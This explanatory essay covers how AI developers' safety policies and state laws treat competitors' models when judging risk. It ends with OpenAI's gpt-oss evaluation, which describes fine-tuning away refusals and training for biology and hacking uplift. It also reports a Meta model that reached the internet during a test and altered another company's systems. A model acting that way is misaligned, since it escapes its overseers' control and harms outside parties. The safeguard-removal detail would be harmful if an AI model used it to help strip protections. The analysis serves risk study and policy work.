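Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), one of the first safety frameworks, already had a rule against counting competitors' models. The policy, which took effect that September, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter protections than the one below. A model would reach level 3 if it either showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help, or substantially increased the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, compared with the risk from sources such as search engines and textbooks.

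In a footnote, Anthropic said that this baseline excluded other advanced AI systems. The company could later move a model down a level if defences against biological or digital attacks improved, or if dangerous information became more widely available. But it would not count the effects of other companies' language models, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic wrote that even if those models posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one.

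The policy would have made it very hard to release a level 3 model's weights. Anthropic assigned levels by what a model could do after further training that cost less than 1% of the original training, and it acknowledged that such training could almost certainly remove a model's refusals. Before Anthropic could deploy a level 3 model, leading experts had to try to get the model's help in causing a catastrophe and fail. If Anthropic wanted to release the weights, the experts also had to be able to modify the model, and Anthropic warned that passing might then be "difficult or impossible". These requirements would have stayed the same even if a competitor had released an equally dangerous open model. However, Anthropic was not publishing its models' weights, so it gave up little by following this part of the policy.

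Anthropic did allow for an extreme emergency. It might loosen its restrictions substantially if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would first consult governments and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. A competitor's release of a similar model would not have been enough. Later versions of the policy gave competitors' behaviour a larger role, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on the subject.

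### What counts as "elsewhere" in California and New York

Two American states have adopted a similar rule. California's SB 53 became law in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both define "catastrophic risk" partly by whether a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

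California's law and New York's amended RAISE Act both exclude risks from information that people can already get publicly in a substantially similar form, but only if it is available "from a source other than a foundation model" (law firm Mayer Brown's 2025 summary of California's law; New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act). Information available only from other foundation models therefore does not qualify for the exclusion.

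According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a range of tasks. The act requires more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training for a "frontier model" but sets no minimum for a foundation model, so the latter term covers almost any general-purpose language model, including small open ones. If a new model explains how to make a dangerous substance, the risk from that information is excluded when a textbook contains much the same explanation, but not when the only other source is a foundation model such as Kimi K3.

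The exclusion still leaves room for dispute. A model may collect facts from fifty scientific papers and turn them into instructions for a beginner, and a developer could argue that the papers already contain the information "in a substantially similar form". Someone might also post a foundation model's answer on an ordinary website, and the developer of the next model could then cite the website as the source. But the exclusion applies only to information, so it doesn't help a developer whose model carries out a cyberattack by itself.

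Both laws work mainly through disclosure. The definition affects which dangers large developers have to address and report, but it doesn't set a level of risk at which they must withhold a model.

### Changes that have nothing to do with AI

The main objections to a fixed baseline appear in Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by an industry association. The first is that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose the 4 successes with internet search came from a trial in 2023, and cheaper laboratory equipment has since raised the figure to 12. A developer still using the old figure would calculate a gain of 26 for its new model, when the model was responsible for only 18.

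This objection is convincing against a baseline that includes everything as it stood on one date, but much weaker against one that leaves out only AI. A developer can repeat the trial with today's equipment and websites without giving the control group an AI model. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this kind of updating, and so do the two state laws, because "publicly accessible" information includes whatever people have published since the laws passed.

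A world without AI is becoming harder to observe. Search engines now show AI-written answers, so researchers have to make sure that a control group really has no AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a method for estimating risk without language models from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. But as more attackers use AI, researchers can learn less from new incidents about what would have happened without it, and they have to rely on older data or on judgement. This difficulty doesn't arise for loss of control over an AI system, where the baseline is zero because the risk doesn't exist without AI.

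Defences need separate treatment. If software companies use AI to repair vulnerabilities, a new model may be less dangerous than it would have been in 2023, and a baseline that ignored the repairs would exaggerate the risk. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, better defences could lower a model's level, whether or not AI had helped to build them, but a competitor's dangerous model could not. The policy treats helpful and harmful uses of AI differently because better defences reduce the harm that the new model can do, while a second dangerous model does not.

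### Developers who do not adopt it

The other objection in the Frontier Model Forum's report is that a fixed standard could hold back developers who follow it while others continue with weaker safeguards. Without industry-wide or international standards, the developers who follow the standard might be unable to continue doing so.

In the invented trial, a developer that used internet search as its baseline would have to withhold even a much weaker model that gave 20 successes, because that is 16 more than search alone. Anyone could still download the existing model that gives 29. Once the models already online have passed the limit, a fixed baseline rules out nearly every capable open model, including some that are safer than the existing ones.

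Supporters can answer that the problem is applying the standard to only some developers. Regulators in other industries set limits for everyone partly so that careful companies don't lose business to careless ones. The exclusions in the two state laws do this on a small scale, because no developer under those laws can point to another company's model to lower its own assessed risk. But states have little power over foreign developers.

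A developer can also publish both figures. If it reports a gain of 26 over internet search and a gain of 1 over the best open model, it can still argue for release from the second figure, but governments can see from the first how far the total has risen. Publishing both follows from what Alaga and Chen recommend and burdens a careful developer much less than withholding the model would, though it does not settle whether to release.

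A developer has the weakest practical reason to withhold a model when it is acting alone and an equally capable model is already online. It is like the fifth mine owner when the other four provide no protection. Masks at the fifth mine would have saved someone who had worked there and at only one other mine, though not the worker who had been at all five. Withholding a model can similarly help if some attackers would fail to find or run the alternative.

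## The case for letting the baseline move under conditions

A developer that keeps to a fixed risk limit may withhold a model even though anyone can download an equivalent one. If it instead counts only the risk a model adds to what is already online, it can release almost anything once a careless competitor has released something similar. Some developers have tried to avoid both results by reserving the right to relax their safeguards, but only on terms they have published beforehand. They accept that these safeguards achieve less once a similar model without them is available.

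In its June 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum contrasted "static historical standards", which a developer sets at one date and never adjusts, with assessments of marginal risk, which change as other models appear. The association's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, so it was largely describing their policies. It warned that a moving baseline could lead to risk creep, and that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone else with a single release. It called the choice between the two approaches an open question and recommended neither.

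Developers need a baseline to decide first whether a model has a dangerous ability, and then whether their safeguards are good enough to release it. A developer can use a fixed baseline for the first decision and still consider competitors in the second. In the invented trial, the new model gave 26 more successes than internet search, which makes it dangerous by a fixed standard. The weakly safeguarded model that gives 29 doesn't change that finding, but it may affect how much the developer's own safeguards can achieve.

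### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, made no allowance for competitors' models. Its second, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, has a section on marginal risk, which Williams and colleagues quote. The section applies when another developer develops or releases a system that reaches either of OpenAI's two levels of dangerous ability, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability if it meets four conditions:

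1. It can "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has done this.
2. It judges that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

This permission is fairly narrow. If a competitor released a model that was dangerously good at hacking, OpenAI could not use the release to justify relaxing its safeguards against biological weapons. It also could not reclassify its own model as less dangerous.

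The wording leaves some gaps. A competitor's unreleased model could count even though attackers can't use it, although the second condition should rule out most such cases. OpenAI also did not define a "meaningful" increase in risk. The fourth condition is hard to apply to open-weight models because tampering may remove any difference in their safeguards. Suppose OpenAI trained an open model to refuse all requests for help with weapons, and a competitor trained a similar model to refuse none. OpenAI's model would be better protected, but an attacker could remove the difference for tens of dollars. The condition therefore requires little of an open model unless OpenAI compares the two models after tampering.

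Williams and colleagues point out that a company which recognises a risk, adopts safeguards and later weakens them because of a competitor will struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. The public acknowledgement would give future plaintiffs evidence, which should discourage OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards lightly. But it also gives the company a reason to describe such a change as something else.

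### Anthropic's clause of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. In October 2024 it added a much broader clause and kept it in the May 2025 version. Under this clause, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds for dangerous ability, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world.

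In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic also promised to keep "more conservative safeguards than the other AI developer".

OpenAI has to confirm what a competitor has done, whereas Anthropic could act on a forecast. OpenAI also has to check that its own contribution to the risk is small before it lowers safeguards. Anthropic assumed that its contribution would be small and gave this as its reason for lowering them.

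Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this an "escape clause" and note that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Many readers had not understood them that way. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the next version, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that the commitments were binding, although Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

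### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a February 2026 rewrite of the policy, argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

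Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Alone, it will at least maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Protecting its weights from theft by the most capable states is now only an industry-wide recommendation. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic previously started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

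An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out what the company will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, a term that applies roughly when AI could replace Anthropic's researchers or has doubled the pace of AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead.
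- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments. It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The appendix contains two promises to delay, but neither applies if even one competitor has a highly capable model with weak safeguards, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. Anthropic adds, however, that it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix does not cover.

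Anthropic has since said that it met the threshold for highly capable models, in a company filing of 10 November quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on the models it expected to build, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The pause goes further than the appendix would require if a careless competitor were close behind. A developer can evidently hold back without waiting for others, although Anthropic can end this pause whenever it chooses.

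### Reporting both kinds of risk

Anthropic also promised to publish a "Risk Report" every three to six months. For each threat, the company will analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It has committed to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems.

Anthropic must meet further requirements if it concludes that the risk from such AI systems across the industry is high, but justifies continuing partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk. It must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report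 along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

These rules make it harder to hide a large total behind a small difference. Anthropic also keeps a fixed baseline for one of its thresholds. To judge whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, it suggests imagining a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A competitor's release therefore doesn't make Anthropic's model look less dangerous on this threshold, but it can affect whether Anthropic goes ahead.

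Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. Under the old clause, they argue, the company would have had an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. They still regret losing the pause, which would have shown the public that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A report that finds the risk unacceptable but defends a release will not have the same effect. Anthropic also still has some incentive to understate its marginal risk, because it can use a small marginal risk to justify a release, but it now has to make that argument in public and get more people to approve it.

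### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's February 2025 version had the loosest condition. The company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept the view that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all relevant developers adopt them.

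In the September version, Google DeepMind may also lower the security it recommends for a model's weights if other publicly available models have similar abilities and weaker security. The February version, which Frontier Model Forum quotes, allowed comparison only with widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September version dropped that condition. The company may also lower the recommended security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

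Microsoft considers competitors' models earlier than OpenAI does, and as part of its ordinary assessment rather than as an exception with conditions. It compares a new model with open-weight models when deciding whether the new model has a dangerous ability and at what level, so the comparison can affect the model's classification as well as the safeguards Microsoft then requires. In the passage that Williams and colleagues quote, Microsoft does not promise to announce that a competitor's model affected the result or to stay more protective than that competitor.

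### The European exemption for weaker models

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, contains a limited moving baseline. In Commitment 6, developers promise to protect powerful models against theft and unauthorised access, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

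The comparison works well for theft. A thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one, so expensive protection for its weights achieves little. The thief's choice is also easier to predict than the choice of someone who already uses a particular chatbot and may not look for another. The exemption covers only weaker models, so a developer whose model equals the best open one must still protect its weights. Developers also have to decide which abilities to compare, because a model can be worse at most tasks but better at chemistry.

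This reasoning doesn't automatically extend to safeguards against misuse. The code covers those in Commitment 5, and Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether developers may consider competitors there. The exemption matters little for a model that its developer intends to publish, since protection against theft is useful only until the release.

### Who checks the conditions

To use a clause like OpenAI's, a developer has to judge that a competitor's model has the dangerous ability, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing the developer's own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues warn that a company under commercial pressure may overestimate the competitor's abilities or underestimate its safeguards, and either mistake would favour relaxing its own safeguards. Even a company's own models are hard to judge. When Anthropic released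 Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them.

Open-weight models make the first two judgements easier. A developer can't see how a closed competitor monitors its customers, but it can download an open model, test it, and measure how quickly fine-tuning removes its refusals. Outside researchers can repeat the tests. The third judgement remains difficult because it depends on what attackers would do.

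Outsiders have begun to check some of these assessments. The evaluation organisation METR examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, with access to a private version and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether a conditional commitment applies could depend on that kind of disagreement.

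According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust much of the reasoning behind them. Williams and Freund wrote that without outside review, the company would be "grading its own homework". Anthropic's policy requires such review only when a report covers highly capable models and is significantly redacted, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it.

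Voluntary commitments to outside checks have since spread. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing legislation that would include testing, auditing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Such evaluators could check a developer's claims about its own safeguards, but they would also need information about the competitor to check a comparison. This is another reason why comparisons with downloadable models are easier to verify.

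### Open models and the US government's review

The US government has designed a review of its own, but for closed models. In June 2026, the president signed an executive order that gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, decide which results would make a model a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for working with developers, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

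The White House framework that officials showed to companies in August defined a covered model as closed-source, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) added that the framework explicitly did not restrict open models after their release. Officials told the companies that they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret after officials had finalised it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). Secrecy is a particular problem for conditional commitments because outsiders can't check whether a developer has met a standard they can't read.

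In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, technology policy scholar MacCarthy (2026) argued that the government should include open models in its AI risk review. He noted that Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems, and that Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. In his view, it makes no sense to exempt the newer model from the same testing because more people will be able to run it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also warned that excluding open models would become harder to defend as their hacking abilities approached those of closed ones.

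The usual objection to testing an open model's safeguards is that attackers will remove them. MacCarthy himself describes an open Chinese model, stripped of its safeguards, that answered a question about making poliovirus to start a pandemic. He replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning the models or by training another model on their answers (distillation). This comparison is weak, since the host of a closed model can watch for both and close the customer's account.

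His argument about ordinary use is stronger. Most people don't tamper with a model, and a model that breaks out of a test or attacks a website unprompted is dangerous even unmodified. Reviewers could also test an open model after removing its safeguards. The ease of removing them is then a reason to review the model before publication, while the developer can still withhold it.

MacCarthy also wants a ban on models that fail. He accepts that foreign copies would remain, but argues that hosting sites and cloud companies subject to American law could stop offering them. He proposes cooperating with China on facilities abroad. A partial ban would directly affect marginal risk. If fewer attackers could find and run an existing dangerous model, it would be a poorer substitute for the next one, and the next developer could less easily use it as an excuse. Governments can therefore lower a moving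 baseline somewhat.

American officials tested the open model Kimi K3 jointly with Britain. But as long as the main framework excludes open models, American developers can publish weights without review under it, and other developers can then include those models in their comparisons.

### Staying just above the weakest

Even perfect verification would leave a problem with the condition that a developer stay more protective than a careless competitor. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models, and 100 attackers start out with each. Four of the developers have safeguards that stop 90 of every 100 attacks, while the fifth has safeguards that stop only 20. The four then relax their safeguards until they stop 25, which is still more than the fifth. The effect depends on how many attackers would have switched to the fifth model anyway:

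| Attackers at the four careful developers who switch to the weakest model | Successful attacks before the change | Successful attacks after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 380 |
| Four in five | 344 | 396 |
| All | 400 | 400 |

If every attacker switches, the number of successful attacks is the same whether the developers relax their safeguards or not, so staying slightly above the weakest developer does no good. If one in five stays, the four developers' changes together allow 52 more successful attacks, an increase of about 15%, even though each of them remains more protective than the fifth. Each of the four, looking only at its own change, would count 13 more, an increase of less than 4%, which it might not consider meaningful.

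The example also supports Google DeepMind's point about collective action. If the fifth developer raised its safeguards to the level the other four started with, only 50 attacks would succeed, whatever the attackers did. The other four could not achieve that by improving their own safeguards as long as attackers could switch to the fifth.

The Frontier Model Forum suggested that developers could commit to safety standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others to compare. It did not specify whether that baseline is the best, the average or the weakest current practice. In the example, the average developer stops 76 attacks in 100 before several developers relax their safeguards and 24 afterward, so even a commitment to match the average would become much weaker.

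Amodei believes that competition can also raise standards. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, and it applies best to developers who compete for the same staff and customers. Anthropic applies the same idea in its promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards, which takes the better developer as the standard, unlike the clauses about careless competitors. But the promise covers only safeguards that burden Anthropic no more than the competitor, and Anthropic need not delay a release to adopt them.

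## What OpenAI measured before releasing gpt-oss

The policies that take competitors' models into account assume that a developer can compare how dangerous different models are. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, and published its methods and many of the results. Few developers had done anything similar.

OpenAI released two models under this name, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and tested mainly the larger one. Without any tampering, the model did not reach OpenAI's High level of dangerous ability. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company then asked two more questions:

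1. Could attackers fine-tune the model until it reached the High level, either in biology and chemistry or in hacking?
2. Would releasing it significantly advance the dangerous things that open models can do in biology?

OpenAI answered no to both questions. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could manage otherwise. The first question uses that fixed threshold, which stays the same even if a competitor releases a dangerous model. The second question is about marginal risk compared with existing open models.

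In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI wrote that it gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than in earlier releases because it could do so little about an open model after publishing it. This is also a reason to give absolute risk more weight, since a mistake about absolute risk would be just as permanent.

### How OpenAI played the attacker

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time, but assumed that this attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. Much of that assumption must rest on limits to the attacker's skill, because the computing time used to train the larger gpt-oss model would also cost a seven-figure sum. Training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. That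 figure leaves out staff, data and failed experiments.

The malicious fine-tuning had two stages. OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none, while its scores on general tests stayed about the same. The company then trained one version further in biology, with web search and expert data, and another in hacking, with practice puzzles. It did not release either version.

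OpenAI used three Chinese open models for comparison: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It had planned to rely mainly on DeepSeek's model, but the other two came out during testing.

OpenAI also compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below the High level. If fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could conclude that it was below that level too. For biology, OpenAI removed o3's refusals to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking the model or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

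### The biology results

OpenAI's paper reports four biology tests of its own:

- Tacit knowledge: multiple-choice questions about things that people normally learn at the laboratory bench or from colleagues.
- Long-form questions: written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release.
- ProtocolQA: short answers that identify and fix a mistake in a published laboratory procedure.
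- TroubleshootingBench: a similar test with 52 unpublished procedures that experts had used themselves.

The scores in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, as percentages, were:

| Test | gpt-oss before fine-tuning | gpt-oss after | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 | o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 76.9 | 80 |
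| Long-form questions | 0.0 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | 72.0 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The expert figures are hard to match. The 80% for tacit knowledge is the score of the answers experts chose most often, and each figure in the last two rows is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

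gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form questions only because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI removed the refusals, but before it added search or biology training, the model scored 62.5. Before this work, developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refuses unsafe requests. On this test, such a report would have made gpt-oss look harmless, although it was about as capable as its rivals.

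After fine-tuning, gpt-oss trailed the best open rival by 5.3 points on the long-form questions, a gap OpenAI considered within the noise. It led by 1.1 points on tacit knowledge, 4.4 on ProtocolQA and 7.3 on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI found the TroubleshootingBench lead statistically significant, and gpt-oss had a significant lead on that test even before fine-tuning.

Whether gpt-oss advanced what open models can do depends on which test matters most. On TroubleshootingBench, the fine-tuned model got about 40% more answers right than the next-best open model. OpenAI had found that models were furthest behind human experts at repairing failed experiments, so an improvement there may help a novice more than another correct answer on a test that every model does well. But gpt-oss still failed about three-quarters of the TroubleshootingBench questions and did clearly worse than o3. OpenAI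 concluded that the release might add a small amount of dangerous ability in biology without significantly advancing the frontier. It published no figure for how large a lead would have counted as significant.

According to OpenAI, tests of Kimi K2 and Qwen3 confirmed that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. In the table, adding these two models makes the most difference on tacit knowledge, where Kimi K2 cuts the lead of gpt-oss from 7 points to about 1. The leads on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench do not change, because DeepSeek R1 was already the strongest rival on both. A developer that had finished testing the same model a few weeks earlier would have compared it against a somewhat different baseline.

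OpenAI's o3 leads gpt-oss fairly clearly on the two troubleshooting tests, by 11 and 6.5 points. On tacit knowledge the two models are about a point apart, with gpt-oss ahead in the text of the paper and o3 ahead in the model card, though OpenAI warned that the two documents used slightly different versions of gpt-oss. The model card adds a fifth test, on solving problems in virology experiments. Every model beat the average human score of 40% on that test, and o3 again came first.

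### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, on four tests. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Its lead over DeepSeek was 3.0 points on a test about human pathogens, 4.5 on one about molecular biology and 4.8 on one about knowledge that only a few experts have.

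"DeepSeek R1 with browsing" was a commercial product, Perplexity Deep Research. OpenAI understood from its maker's statements that it ran on DeepSeek's model with search added, and perhaps some extra training. On the test of rare expert knowledge, DeepSeek R1 scored 26.7 on its own and Perplexity's version scored 43.1, while fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 47.9. The lead for gpt-oss therefore shrinks from 21 points to about 5 when DeepSeek's model also has search. Most of the 21-point lead comes from gpt-oss being able to search the web when DeepSeek R1 alone could not.

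The extra biology training, by contrast, achieved little here. With its refusals removed and search added, gpt-oss had already scored 49.6, slightly more than after the biology training. An attacker might have got most of the benefit from those two simpler steps.

### The hacking results

OpenAI measured hacking ability with "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver exploits a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. It trained the model on 264 of them and kept a professional-level set for the final test. The fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on that set. It did slightly better than the original gpt-oss, but the improvement was within the margin of error.

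An attacker can also simply try again. OpenAI estimated how far repetition would help with this formula:

*share of puzzles solved in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)*

Here *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt. An *α* of 1 means that the attempts are independent, and a smaller value means that the model tends to fail in the same way each time. OpenAI fitted the formula to its results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. Someone searching open-source code for weaknesses on a private computer might manage that many, but someone attacking a live system would risk detection long before then.

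The harder tests were five "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. OpenAI rated four of them easy and one medium. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. OpenAI reported some success with hints in the paper but none in the model card.

A score of zero is informative about absolute ability, because a model that can't complete an easy simulated attack is unlikely to carry out a difficult real one alone. It is useless for ranking models, because one that nearly succeeds gets the same score as one that makes no progress. OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's and did not test the three open rivals, so it didn't measure marginal risk over open models in this field. Its case for release there depended on the first question, whether gpt-oss could reach the High level.

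The model's failures came from misjudging its time, making mistakes with its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI classed most of these as general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, and few as gaps in hacking knowledge. A developer could therefore make a later model better at hacking just by making it better at long tasks. Kimi K3's simulated network attack came less than a year after these tests.

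### Which way the errors point

OpenAI gave gpt-oss expensive extra training but did not do the same for rival models. It used specially written prompts to get past the rivals' refusals, but did not give them web search in its own biology tests. This unequal treatment makes the rivals look weaker than they would be if the same attacker used them, so it exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds to what is already available. OpenAI expected most differences in the set-up to favour gpt-oss, and reasoned that a rival that still scored higher must be more capable.

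How much the rival models would have gained is unknown. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models and found that their dangerous abilities rose substantially, especially in larger ones. Some of that rise may come just from the models no longer refusing requests, and OpenAI's prompts had already partly dealt with refusals.

SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3, because their developers released them after it had finished its analysis. This probably also exaggerates the lead of gpt-oss, since the 3 to 5 points are only a lead over an older rival. OpenAI's own follow-up tests found the two newer models competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. No outside group checked that finding, even though the answer to the second question depends on it more than on any other.

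Other errors make gpt-oss look less dangerous than it is. OpenAI's training data were fairly small and left out whole skills, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities in real software. Its tools were basic, and other researchers have improved results by letting a model delegate parts of a task. A determined attacker could also put back some hazardous material that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. This might achieve little, since OpenAI found that gpt-oss scored about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without the same cuts. That result also suggests that removing the material had not made gpt-oss much safer.

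Chance affects all the scores. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly:

*margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ number of questions)*

This gives a margin of about 7 points in either direction on SecureBio's 200-question molecular biology test, and about 12 on its 70-question test of rare expert knowledge. The margin for the difference between two models can be narrower if both answer the same questions. Even so, the lead over DeepSeek R1 with search is about nine questions on the first test and three on the second. If two models answered separate sets of questions, each set would need about 2,400 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of four points.

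OpenAI acknowledged that some of its intervals were several points wide, which made it hard to conclude that two models were comparable. Although random error favours neither model, a small, noisy test makes release more likely if a developer may release a model unless the tests show a significant advance. A developer could correct for this by deciding beforehand how large an advance it would tolerate and then showing that the true difference is probably smaller, which takes many more questions.

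Most of the tests are also harmless stand-ins for the real task, and nobody knows whether they overstate or understate how much a model would help. On the long-form questions, the open models scored about 70%, against an expert estimate of about 20%, yet they did much worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. A novice might get excellent written answers and still fail to grow a culture. A model might also help people in ways that none of the tests capture, for instance by keeping them from giving up.

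Finally, OpenAI treated test scores as the only difference between models, though it conceded that models may also differ in how easy they are to run and retrain, and in how often they make things up. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes. As with Muse Spark Open, equal scores understate what a release adds if more people can run the model.

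No single adjustment can correct for all of this. The evidence is fairly good that gpt-oss was not far ahead of other open models in biology in August 2025. But this isn't enough to estimate the risk, because no one knows how many more people could cause harm for each additional point on TroubleshootingBench.

### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. As a result, it added training data about errors in laboratory procedures and created TroubleshootingBench, a new test whose answers a model could not have seen online. This test produced the result that counts most against OpenAI's conclusion.

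METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, though the table in METR's account adds up to eight. METR had marked six as highly urgent, and it considered five of those implemented and one partly addressed.

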